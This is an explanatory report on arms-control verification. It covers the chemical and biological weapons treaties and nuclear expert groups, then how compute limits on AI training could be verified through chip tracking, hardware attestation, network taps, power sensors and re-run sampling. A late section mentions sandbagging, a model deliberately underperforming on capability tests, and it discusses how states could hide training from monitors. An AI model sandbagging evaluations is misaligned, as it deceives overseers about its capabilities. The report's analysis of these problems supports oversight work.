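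Russia told Britain to use Article IX's clarification procedure, under which one state asks another to explain a doubtful situation. Kelle notes that Britain instead raised the matter in the Executive Council without invoking the article. The technical assistance visit was much safer, because Britain could invite the OPCW to its own territory and get independent confirmation without Russian cooperation.

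Member states and the OPCW created other tools for Syria, including a fact-finding mission to establish whether chemical attacks had taken place and a team to identify the perpetrators. These reduced the need for a challenge inspection, though they investigated the use of chemical weapons more than hidden production.

The procedure may still deter cheating somewhat, since a state planning to build a secret plant cannot be sure that nobody will ever request an inspection. But the threat of inspection becomes less convincing each time a government makes a serious accusation without requesting one. After nearly 30 years without a request, the first would also be a much bigger diplomatic event than it would have been in 1998. Better instruments would make inspectors more likely to find something, but requesting an inspection would still be politically difficult.

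### Forensics and artificial intelligence

After the chemical attacks in Syria, governments wanted to identify the attackers as well as the chemicals. In chemical forensics, chemists look for impurities and other traces in a sample that can indicate how someone made the chemical or where the ingredients came from. To link the sample to a source, they need something to compare it with, such as a sample from a known stockpile. A good match shows only where the chemical probably came from, so investigators still need other evidence to say who ordered the attack.

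The SAB had described this kind of work in 2012 as a possible new capability that would require a lot of cooperation between laboratories. It held a workshop on the subject in 2016, and a working group on investigative science met from 2018 and reported in December 2019. A group devoted to chemical forensics first met in March 2024 and held its fifth meeting in Helsinki in June 2025, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Fifth Meeting of the Scientific Advisory Board's Temporary Working* (2025). According to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at its Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025), the Director-General expected the group's final report in early 2026. The final report was not yet on the OPCW's list of SAB documents on 3 March 2026.

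The board's work on AI moved faster. It recommended a working group in May 2024, and the Director-General announced one that July. The group's mandate ran from 1 January to 31 December 2025. It had 15 members from 14 countries, drawn from the SAB, universities and the technology and chemical industries. They met in person in The Hague in April and September and in Shanghai, with China as host, in June. The European Union and the United States helped to pay for the work. The Director-General could start this study without a vote of member states, which helps explain why it took months rather than years.

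The group studied how AI affects chemistry and the OPCW's own work, not how to verify limits on AI. In its March 2026 report, it made 16 recommendations and warned that AI tools and automated laboratories could reduce the skill and time needed to develop toxic chemicals. It advised the OPCW to help states recognise signs of misuse, such as unusual patterns of queries to software that plans chemical syntheses. It also advised the Secretariat to hire data scientists and software engineers. AI could help staff process declarations, but human experts would review and approve the results.

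One of the group's recommendations, which addresses the problem the Novichok case exposed, is to use AI to explore chemicals related to known warfare agents and predict how toxic they are and how instruments would detect them. This could help laboratories prepare for an agent before anyone uses it. But the results would also help someone looking for a weapon outside the schedules, so the OPCW would have to decide how much to share with the laboratories and governments that need them.

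## Expert groups without a verification treaty, 1991 to now

The Biological Weapons Convention bans a class of weapons, as the chemical treaty does, but it has no inspectors. It entered into force in 1975 and had 189 member states by May 2025. Members may not make or keep germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so the same bacteria can be legal in a vaccine plant and illegal in a weapons plant. In September 1991, a conference reviewing the treaty set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX (short for "verification experts"), to study possible ways to verify the ban.

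The timing was good because the Cold War was ending and the chemical weapons talks were a year from completion. In 1992, according to VERTIC's *Trust & Verify* (2025), President Boris Yeltsin issued a decree banning breaches of the biological treaty, and the Russian government said it had stopped offensive research. UN inspectors were also investigating Iraq's biological programme.

### What VEREX studied

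VEREX was open to every member of the convention. Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian ambassador, chaired it. A verification official from the US arms control agency led the American delegation, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1993). The group held four two-week sessions in Geneva between March 1992 and September 1993.

VEREX's mandate, reproduced in its *Report* (1993), was to look for measures that could reveal forbidden agents, or weapons and equipment for spreading them. The experts had to describe and assess these measures in technical terms and adopt their report by consensus. They had no authority to propose a verification system.

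The experts assessed each measure against six criteria. They asked how much information it would provide or miss, whether it could distinguish forbidden from permitted work, and whether it could settle doubts about a state's conduct. They also considered the staff and technology it would need, its financial, legal and safety consequences, and its effect on research, industry and trade secrets.

Delegations suggested 21 measures at the first session. The group revised the list later, but the original version shows the range:

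| Type of measure | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Information monitoring | Following scientific publications, national laws, and data on trade and production; sharing information between states |
| Data exchange | Declarations and notifications by states |
| Remote sensing | Satellites, aircraft and observers on the ground |
| Inspection from outside a site | Samples, observation and audits |
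| Exchange visits | Visits under international arrangements |
| Inspection inside a site | Interviews, visual checks, a search for key equipment, audits, samples and medical examinations |
| Continuous monitoring | Instruments or resident staff |

The experts agreed that no single measure could reliably show whether a state was breaking the treaty. Some measures could not distinguish permitted from forbidden activity at all. A satellite image, for instance, may show a laboratory's roof and power supply but not what is growing inside.

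The experts then examined five combinations as examples. One combined declarations and shared information with satellite images and visual inspection. Another used only on-site methods, such as interviews, audits and samples. They found that a combination could sometimes achieve more than its parts, because inspectors can use one measure to decide where to direct another. If a state declares that a plant makes animal vaccine, inspectors know which equipment and records to expect there. The experts identified declarations as useful in combination more often than any other measure.

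The experts also warned that combining measures could add to their limitations. Suppose three measures each have a 30 per cent chance of revealing a secret programme and a 5 per cent chance of raising suspicion about an innocent country. If they work independently:

chance that at least one reveals the programme = 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66 per cent

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14 per cent

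Detection roughly doubles, but false alarms nearly triple. If all three measures depend on the same false declaration, they are not independent and detection improves by less. VEREX's summary report contains no such probabilities, so negotiators could not use it to calculate how much a given set of measures would improve detection.

VEREX also had some evidence from trial inspections. The Netherlands and Canada had jointly inspected a large vaccine plant, and Britain had inspected a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three governments reported that the inspectors' access had not compromised commercial secrets. This was evidence against one of the main objections to inspections, but it came from only two sites. As VEREX summarised them, the trials also showed little about whether inspectors would have found a weapons programme.

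In September 1993 the experts agreed that some of the measures would strengthen the convention, but they had not agreed on which agents to cover or in what quantities. According to a paper they attached to the report, many of the measures could not work without agreed lists, which would be difficult to draw up.

### From the report to the failed protocol

A majority of member states asked for a special conference to consider VEREX's report, and 61 took part in a preparatory meeting in April 1994, according to the BWC Special Conference's documents. At the conference, the European Union called VEREX's results an "excellent foundation" and wanted a draft verification protocol before the next review conference in 1996. But it also warned that binding rules might be hard to apply without a list of agents, and it pointed out that VEREX had not dealt with alleged use of biological weapons, according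 to the conference's records.

The conference created the Ad Hoc Group, also open to all members, to draft a legally binding agreement. Under the part of the mandate that Dando and Whitby (2025) reproduce, the negotiators could draw on VEREX's measures where appropriate, and the agreement had to cover all relevant facilities and be reliable, cheap, non-discriminatory and as unintrusive as possible. VEREX had given them a list of options, but no evidence of how much reliability they would lose by limiting inspectors' access.

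The talks began in 1995 and lasted more than six years. By spring 2001 Tóth, who chaired this group too, had proposed a compromise text with declarations, visits to facilities, investigations of suspected violations and an international organisation to carry them out. The United States rejected it that July. Its chief negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not catch determined violators but would expose American biodefence work and trade secrets, and that further redrafting could not fix this. The other governments did not go ahead without the United States.

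**Technical causes.** A biological weapons programme can use ordinary equipment. Vaccine manufacturers also grow microbes in fermenters, separate them in centrifuges and dry them. The chemical weapons negotiators had faced a similar problem, but they could set reporting thresholds in kilograms or tonnes. These work poorly for something that reproduces. If bacteria divide every 30 minutes, they divide 20 times in ten hours:

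2²⁰ ≈ 1,050,000

With enough nutrients and space, one milligram of a biological agent would grow to about a kilogram. A state could therefore destroy its stock before an inspection and grow more afterwards. Nuclear safeguards inspectors can check whether 8 kg of plutonium is missing, but inspectors at a biological facility have no comparable fixed quantity to account for.

Biological weapons production also has no clear signature. A nuclear explosion sends seismic waves across borders, but a fermenter produces nothing that a distant station could identify as a weapon. Even a positive sample may be ambiguous, because anthrax bacteria occur naturally in soil and a laboratory may legitimately keep them to develop a vaccine. Inspectors would often have to judge what the scientists intended.

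**Political causes.** VEREX had already recorded concerns about commercial secrets and national security. A drug company may have spent years developing a microbial strain, and an inspector could carry it away on a swab. Biodefence laboratories study dangerous agents and how an attacker might use them, so a visit could reveal a country's weaknesses or make defensive research look like a weapons programme.

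Governments also disagreed about export controls, a dispute that no experiment could have resolved. Under the treaty's Article X, members must facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of biological materials and equipment for peaceful purposes. Several developing countries objected to controls that other members applied to them, while the United States and its allies in the Australia Group wanted to keep those controls.

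The technical and political problems made each other worse. Inspectors would have needed more access to detect violations reliably, which would have increased the risk to companies and biodefence laboratories. Weaker inspections would have reduced that risk but supported Mahley's argument that the protocol would not catch cheats. VEREX could have clarified this trade-off by testing how much inspectors learned at different levels of access. But better evidence would probably not have settled the argument over exports, and it might not have changed American policy on biodefence.

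The negotiators did not plan for much scientific help after the treaty either. According to The Trench, the last draft left members to decide later whether to create a scientific advisory board like the OPCW's.

### The working group and the science review

Biological Weapons Convention members set up a new working group in 2022. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the group covers seven subjects, including compliance and verification, scientific developments and international cooperation. It must adopt its final report by consensus. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) says members will consider the final report at their 2027 review conference, or earlier if a majority ask for a special conference, the same procedure they used after VEREX.

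The proposed science review mechanism has made more progress than verification. In August 2025 the chair, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, presented a version that drew on the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board. Delegates then discussed what "consensus" should mean in the mechanism's reports, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025). Strict consensus would let a single participant block a finding that a government disliked.

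The working group failed to finish its report in December 2025 (CBW Events, *Closure of WG7, some reflections*, 2025) and scheduled more meetings for 2026. In August 2026 delegates agreed on wording to let the mechanism set up temporary working groups and on most of the text about choosing its officers, but they again put off the consensus question (CBW Events, 2026). NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also found progress on how often the mechanism would report. Transfer controls, which had divided the protocol negotiators 25 years earlier, remained deeply contested.

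By the end of August, the draft was on its seventh revision, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), and the group had five negotiating days left. In a video address to the group on 7 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted that the convention still had no permanent body to assess science and no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026)).

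A science mechanism would help members keep up with changes in biology, but it would not by itself give anyone the right to inspect a laboratory. It could prepare for verification if members let it investigate which signs of a weapons programme inspectors could observe. VERTIC has begun similar research outside the convention, using invented scenarios of weapons production to identify what monitors might look for.

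### Nuclear disarmament and the GSE model

Scientists working on nuclear disarmament have clearer things to measure. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium emit radiation, and countries have long counted missiles and bombers under treaties. But to verify that warheads are eliminated, inspectors would have to check them at several stages, from removal to storage, and no owner wants to reveal a warhead's design.

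In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted by 175 to none to create a group of government experts on disarmament verification. It met in 2018 and 2019, and a successor group met in 2022 and 2023. VERTIC, meanwhile, promoted a scientific group openly modelled on the GSE. *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* describes workshops in Vienna and Pretoria in April 2017, where 33 people from 11 countries considered the idea. Participants thought that scientists could develop methods while politics was unfavourable, as seismologists had done. The paper also acknowledges that a disarmament group, unlike the GSE, would have to cover many kinds of material, equipment and facility, some of them very sensitive.

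Brazil and Norway took up the proposal at the United Nations and suggested that the group study eight subjects, including states' declarations, the dismantling of warheads, the conversion of secret material and the closure of weapons plants. VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* describes a meeting where a speaker explained that the group would develop approaches to likely problems, not design the verification system for a particular treaty. Others asked who would sit on the group, who would pay for it, and how it would work with the scientific group already advising members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

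The UN General Assembly passed the resolution *Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024) by 164 votes to 1, with 1 abstention. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General asked governments for their views. The European Union replied that more international cooperation on verification would help achieve and maintain a world without nuclear weapons. Russia doubted in its reply that scientists could usefully develop verification methods before a treaty was in sight. States also discussed the idea of an expert group at informal meetings in 2025, where several participants recommended the GSE as a precedent. Most accepted that verification depends on the treaty, but thought systematic preparation would still help future negotiators.

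The General Assembly approved the new group later that year. When introducing the proposal, Brazil said that waiting until 2027 for the first meeting would avoid costs in the UN's 2026 budget and give governments time to discuss funding (UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025)). Brazil described the group as a "platform of scientific exchange" that would organise existing knowledge and add to it.

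The Secretary-General will send the group's report to all member states. The resolution, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, also invites the Conference on Disarmament to "reflect on the report as appropriate". The GSE, by contrast, reported to the Conference after every session. Meanwhile, a separate expert panel is due to present six policy memos in Geneva on 10 December 2026, according to UNIDIR's *Exploring verification pathways* (2026).

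### Signals, tests and political openings

The GSE had nearly 18 years to develop and test its design before a political opening came. VEREX's report, by contrast, led to negotiations within about a year, but its experts had spent only eight weeks in session and had discussed just two trial inspections. A treaty therefore needs a political opening, but technical work can begin long before one appears.

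The lack of a measurable signal hurt the biological experts more. Seismologists disagreed about how to interpret small events, but they could all record the same waves and compare their results, while biologists had no equivalent signal. This serious obstacle does not fully explain the failure, because governments accepted inspections of dual-use chemical plants. The chemical negotiators had lists of substances, reporting thresholds and dozens of trial inspections to work with.

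The GSE could also organise repeated joint tests much more easily. A country could send seismic readings to scientists in Geneva without letting foreigners into a factory, and the same data were useful for studying earthquakes. A realistic biological test requires access to a company's production line or a defence laboratory, and a realistic disarmament test may require access to a weapons site. To run such tests, governments have to accept some of the risks of inspection before they have much evidence that it works.

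Nuclear experts can avoid part of this problem by practising on stand-in objects, as Britain and Norway did in their joint work on dismantling warheads. But the two countries are allies, so their exercises could not show whether rivals would trust the same procedure. The new UN group could try to arrange such exercises between states that distrust each other. It has only four two-week sessions, the same meeting time as VEREX, so governments would have to fund most of the work at their own laboratories between sessions, as they did for the GSE.

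## What can be verified about computing power and models, 2023–2026

Unlike the biological weapons negotiators, anyone who wants to limit AI training has a fixed quantity to count. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which fill buildings and draw a lot of electricity, and very few companies can make them. *Verification of Frontier AI*, by the UN Scientific Advisory Board (a separate body from the OPCW's board), gives similar reasons for starting with compute.

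### A sample rule and its arithmetic

Suppose governments agree that nobody may carry out a training run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP without declaring it. The figure has a precedent. As Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, point out, a US executive order of 2023 temporarily required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that cloud companies could use to calculate how much compute a customer has had:

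compute = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. A chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second and a utilisation of 40 per cent performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. For the sample rule:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A developer can divide those chip-days in different ways. The power figures below assume about one kilowatt per chip, based on the estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) that a site with 10,000 NVIDIA H100-class chips uses about 10 megawatts (MW).

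| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 days | 1,000 MW |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 100 MW |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 10 MW |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 1 MW |

A developer that wants to finish a training run quickly therefore needs a very large and conspicuous site. With a tenth of the power, it could finish the run in under ten months. With 1,000 chips, the run would take so long that the model would be obsolete before it was finished.

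The run is harder to detect if it is split between sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each could finish in the same 29 days if they worked together without losing efficiency. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warn that sites of about this size might be able to do so. Harack, Trager and colleagues, an Oxford-led group, assume the same as a precaution in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Watching only the largest data centres is therefore not enough.

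To enforce the sample rule, verifiers have to establish who holds the chips, where they are, what they computed and which model resulted. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this job into checking the computing a country has declared and looking for computing it hasn't. For declared computing, verifiers must confirm that each model came from the work described and has the required properties. They must also confirm that the known data centres did no undeclared computing and that there are no hidden data centres. The IAEA learned to make much the same distinction, between correct and complete declarations, from the undeclared sites in Iraq.

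Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features inside chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. They argue that each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully developed, so a violator would have to defeat all six. They treat satellite images as a less robust supplement. The table groups the main methods slightly differently and adds chip counts.

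| Method | What it can show | What the host has to expose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and inspections | How many chips a declared site holds | The building and its capacity |
| Hardware attestation | What a chip has loaded or run, or roughly where it is | Only the agreed statement, if the chip is secure |
| Network taps | That records match the data the chips exchanged | Fingerprints of the data |
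| Re-running samples | That declared work produced the declared result | Code, data and models, inside a protected facility |
| Power and satellite evidence | The size of a site and how hard it is working | Electricity use and the outside of the building |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Anything that somebody knows | Whatever people disclose or spies find |

### Counting chips and looking for hidden sites

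Counting chips requires no new technology. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to show that none were removed. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start immediately, provided they let the inspectors in.

New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can produce them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site, or stop production if tracking failed.

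Chips already sold are a bigger problem. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. It had located the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total, although it was looking just for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. These probably belong to many different owners, so a million is an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, not an estimate of it. But 100,000 chips could complete the sample run in a month, and that is only half a per cent of the world's stock.

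Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers normally used for much larger buildings. The coolers for 1,000 chips look like those on a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its test and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their detection limit rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

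Similarly, electricity records show a utility that a site draws 10 MW, but not what the power is for. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, of which US officials have identified 137 in the United States alone. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore cannot rule out that a state could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the upper end of that range would be difficult. This range is uncomfortably close to the size of site that the sample rule has to detect.

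### Finding out what the chips did

A count of chips shows what a country could have trained, but not what it trained. A data centre that spends all day answering users' questions may look the same from outside as one training a new model.

A chip with **hardware attestation** holds a secret key and uses it to sign statements, such as which software and model it has loaded. The verifier checks the signature without seeing the model. Some leading chips already have a version of this, called confidential computing, which also hides data while the chip processes it. Attestation could also support claims about a chip's location. If a chip answers a server's signed challenge within 10 milliseconds, it can be no more than 1,500 km from the server, since nothing travels faster than light.

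All of this depends on the chip's signed statements being true. Anyone who extracted the key could sign false ones, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined state. A rival government would also have to believe that the manufacturer had not built in a secret weakness, and Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found no consensus among experts on whether hardware methods could work between rival states. Estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

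**Network taps.** Chips in a large training run constantly exchange data, and a tap copies this traffic from the cables. Taps can be added to existing data centres and do not require anyone to trust the AI chips. To protect secrets, a tap gives the verifier only a hash of the traffic, a short string calculated from the data, from which nobody can feasibly reconstruct the data. The operator keeps the full records and must later produce whichever ones the verifier asks for. A record that has been altered will no longer match its hash.

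The tap could leak secrets or let hidden messages through. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway that splits the light in an optical cable, so that each side can process its own copy on its own equipment. The gateway would also erase hidden signals, such as those in the timing of messages. A small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device. The design is meant to show that a cluster ran no undeclared work, but it would not show whether the declared work was allowed.

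Scher and Thiergart suggest the simpler approach of limiting the network. A group of 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but only a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry text to users, but it would be far too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run elsewhere. Verifiers would need to inspect the cables but would not have to see any code.

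**Re-running samples.** Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed in 2023 that verifiers could check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya from June 2026, combines this idea with network taps. In this system, the verifier picks records at random, and computers in an isolated facility repeat the work and compare the results. Each government supplies its own computers, so neither has to trust the other's.

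Random sampling makes this affordable. Suppose an operator has falsified 1 per cent of its records and the verifier checks 300:

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

The same calculation on two chips can give slightly different answers, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a similar check for customers of AI companies. To allow for these differences, the check accepts results within a set tolerance. Narrowing the tolerance could catch smaller deceptions but would raise more false alarms.

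False alarms matter more in an automated system because it makes so many checks. Cankaya expects such a system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. At five million a day, a fault in one check per million would produce about 1,800 alarms a year even if nobody cheated. If governments got used to dismissing alarms as faults, one that cheated could use the same excuse. Cankaya wants governments to agree in advance on a series of steps, each disclosing more, that ends with a finding of error or intent. The working paper does not specify those steps and asks specialists in other kinds of arms control to help design them.

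Even perfect re-running shows only that the declared work took place. To check for undeclared work, verifiers must also compare the total chip-time the declared work needed with the chip-time available. A country with a million monitored chips has 365 million chip-days a year, and the sample run needs 0.8 per cent of them. To rule out a hidden run of that size, verifiers would have to account for more than 99 per cent of the country's chip-time. Large reprocessing plants caused the same difficulty for material accountancy.

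**Power sensors.** A meter on the electricity supply could help estimate total computing, since every calculation uses energy. Kimpson and colleagues tested this on NVIDIA A100 chips, an older model. The energy per operation varies with things the operator controls, so the same amount of electricity can correspond to very different amounts of computing. In the worst case, power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of what the machine could do at full speed in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 100 because chips run faster in some formats. A schedule designed to hide work from the meter concealed at least 41 per cent.

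The limit fell to 5.9 per cent when the verifier could also re-run the declared work and observe the chip's settings, among other restrictions. This is a big improvement, but at a site with 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, 5.9 per cent of peak would still add up to the sample run's 10²⁶ operations in about 196 days.

Power readings may be better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a clamp-on sensor to measure the current supplied to a single NVIDIA H200 while the chip was idle or running a finished model (inference). A monitor trained on these readings raised an alarm when the current departed from the usual pattern. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference on the test day, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted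 work.

At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, and a real system could combine readings from many chips, but the result is still far from a working monitor. The model was also tiny by current standards. The method also depends on a good initial recording. When the recording left out some permitted work, the monitor sometimes raised alarms almost continuously, which made the fault obvious. But if the operator had tampered with the recording, the monitor could miss hidden training without any sign of a problem.

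Kimpson also summarises two other 2026 studies, which trained software on examples of both permitted and forbidden work. Gargiulo and Kulp identified training from a chip's electrical current with 97 per cent accuracy on unfamiliar types of model, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 per cent using the chips' internal readings. Against some disguises new to the software, detection fell as low as 48 and 43 per cent respectively, though Gargiulo and Kulp raised their detection rate back to at least 98 per cent with an additional test. These results are encouraging, but the researchers invented the disguises themselves, and a state would have more time and a stronger motive to find better ones.

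### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

People can reveal things that instruments miss, such as a hidden site or false accounts. Someone is more likely to do so when more people know. Suppose each person involved in a secret training run has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it is about 87 per cent with 200 people, but only 18 per cent with 20. A government can lower these chances by choosing loyal staff and threatening them, and the chances would then no longer be independent.

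Interviews may expose contradictions between coworkers' accounts. Baker and colleagues mention improved lie detection as a possible aid but warn that governments could abuse it. Intelligence agencies can act without the host's consent, but they rarely want to show their evidence to other countries. The agencies can also be wrong about what to look for, as the inspectors sent to Tarmiya in Iraq discovered.

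### Where the main studies disagree on readiness

The three broadest studies agree that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale computing. They differ on which methods would be available first and how much states could rely on each.

| | Available soonest | Needs more time | Staff-based methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Chip counts and inspections | Most other methods, which need years of research | Likely to be effective |
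| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblowers and other staff-based methods | Chip features, taps and sensors | Could each be a full layer, but with unclear effectiveness |
| Harack and colleagues | Devices outside the chip, perhaps within months; existing confidential computing | New features inside chips, which need several years | Quick to set up, but less suited to carry an agreement alone |

The disagreement is partly about what "ready" means. Engineers may well be able to build and install a network tap within months, as Harack and colleagues suggest. Baker and colleagues ask whether it would withstand a state trying to evade it, and think the technical methods will probably fail that test until much more research is done. These positions are compatible, and Harack and colleagues themselves judge that rules on data centre computing are not verifiable today but would be after five years of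 serious effort. Resistance to attack is the better standard for an agreement between rivals.

The areas of agreement are also weaker evidence than they look, because the groups overlap. Aaron Scher of MIRI contributed to the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage, a specialist in AI policy, contributed to both that report and the one by Baker and colleagues. The six layers are not fully independent either. Network taps and power sensors would probably both rely on trusted computers to analyse or repeat the declared work, so a flaw in those computers could undermine two layers at once.

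Scher and Thiergart argue that governments can often make up for missing technology by granting inspectors more access. A government that let foreign inspectors work permanently inside its data centres would need fewer sophisticated devices, but its secrets would be at greater risk.

### The 2026 pilots

In 2026 two companies began to build complete systems. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is combining network taps with re-running on a rack of H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. It wants the system to support claims, for example that a set of chips does only inference, or that a model in use is the one that passed certain tests. Amodo has not yet published results for the whole system. The best results from its equipment so far come from Kimpson of the University of Melbourne, who used a chip that Amodo hosted.

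Amodo is also working on a way to prove that a computer has erased its memory, so that an operator cannot keep a forbidden model there between inspections. The verifier sends enough random numbers to fill the memory and then asks for them back. A computer that still held something else would not have room for all of them. According to Amodo's *Memory Wipes*, the aim is to do this in minutes, but experiments on a tray of H200s ran into difficulties because users cannot directly control where the devices store data. A small part of the memory may also be impossible to wipe.

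The start-up Lucid Computing is concentrating on attacks against verification systems. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers with 16 H100 chips in total, installed at a government-funded research institute and running real work. The system is meant to verify where the chips are, what they are used for and which model they have loaded. One device starts before the rest of the server, checks the server's software and signs the power readings, while other equipment monitors the network. A separate computer compares these signals with a signed description of the job.

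The institute runs the team that tries to break the system, and Lucid does not see the test plan in advance. Both have agreed to publish the results, including failures. Lucid has set itself targets for the 18-month project, such as detecting any unauthorised move of the chips and estimating the amount of computing from power use to within 10 per cent. No results are available yet.

This design is much better than a test in which the builder also plays the cheat, and it addresses a weakness of the early chemical weapons trials, where the hosts had nothing to hide. But the institute is not a rival state, and the scale is small. A 10 per cent error at a site with 100,000 chips comes to 3.65 million chip-days a year, which is more than the sample run needs. Lucid Computing accepts that the project will not produce a "treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has worked out how to scale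 from two servers to 100,000 chips. The project also cannot check undeclared computers.

Lucid reports Amodo's assessment that the field has made good progress on algorithms but much less on almost everything else. Work on securing the computers that re-run samples, on checking that taps are properly installed, and on physical security is not on track. Attack tests of re-running have not begun. The two companies are unusually frank about this, perhaps because they also want to attract researchers and money. Lucid is offering researchers free use of a cabinet in a data centre in Sunnyvale, California, if they commit to publishing their results. However, Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* does not guarantee that the cabinet will contain any AI chips.

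Rival states have no comparable joint test. American and Chinese engineers have not yet tried to break the same network tap, whereas seismologists from both sides of the Cold War could compare recordings of the same earthquake. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, which Cankaya wrote after a workshop of about 40 people in Berkeley, reported that China had almost no researchers working on verification for AI treaties.

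### Why models are harder to verify than computing

Many of the rules governments might want concern what a model can do. For example, they could require developers to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and to withhold it if it does. According to Scher and Thiergart, verifying such a rule involves at least three problems: testing the right model, keeping both sides' secrets during the test, and making sure the test measures what it should.

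Confirming which model is in use is mostly a computer security problem. Verifiers can compare a hash of the model they test with a hash of the model in use. Confidential computing could let them run their tests without seeing the model or showing the developer their questions. But even a little further training changes the hash, and verifiers would then have to decide whether to test the model again. They would also have to know about every copy, and people can copy and move a model file far more easily than they can move a warehouse of chips.

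Whether the test accurately measures what a model can do is a scientific question that better security does not answer. A model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can. If it fails, the task may be beyond it, or the testers may have asked in the wrong way. A developer could train a model to do well on known tests. The model might also deliberately perform below its ability, a problem called sandbagging, which Harack and colleagues list among the open challenges. Inspectors face a similar imbalance when they try to prove that a country has no hidden weapons plant, but they know what such a plant would look like.

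The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models, because methods for studying the models' inner workings are not yet reliable enough. There is a definite fact about where a chip is or how many operations it has performed, whether or not inspectors can establish it, but scientists have no agreed way to measure whether a model is "safe to release". Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish whether a model scores below a set level on a particular test, which states could eventually verify, from whether a low score makes the world safer.

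Negotiators face a dilemma because the quantities that are easiest to verify are the poorest measures of danger. Cankaya argues that a model's total training compute is too coarse to reveal most violations that would matter, and wants evidence detailed enough to identify every use of a model. Such evidence could support many more rules, including bans on particular uses, but it would also involve far more confidential data and many more checks that could go wrong. Governments that distrust each other may accept only a coarse rule in a first agreement.

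### How a fixed compute limit loses its meaning

A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP is only a stand-in for the capabilities that worry governments, and the relationship between the two keeps changing. Koopmanschap and Barten describe two trends that weaken the limit. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with less computing, so the limit has to fall over time to keep covering that capability. Better hardware also fits the same amount of computing into smaller buildings, and new training methods spread the computing across more buildings.

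Suppose better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous capability tenfold. A developer could then reach it with 10²⁵ FLOP and never have to declare the run. If governments lowered the limit to match, verifiers would have to find much smaller sites. The table uses the same chip as before:

| Limit | Chips needed for a 29-day run | Power | Can satellites find a site that nobody has hidden? |
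|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,000,000 | 1,000 MW | Yes |
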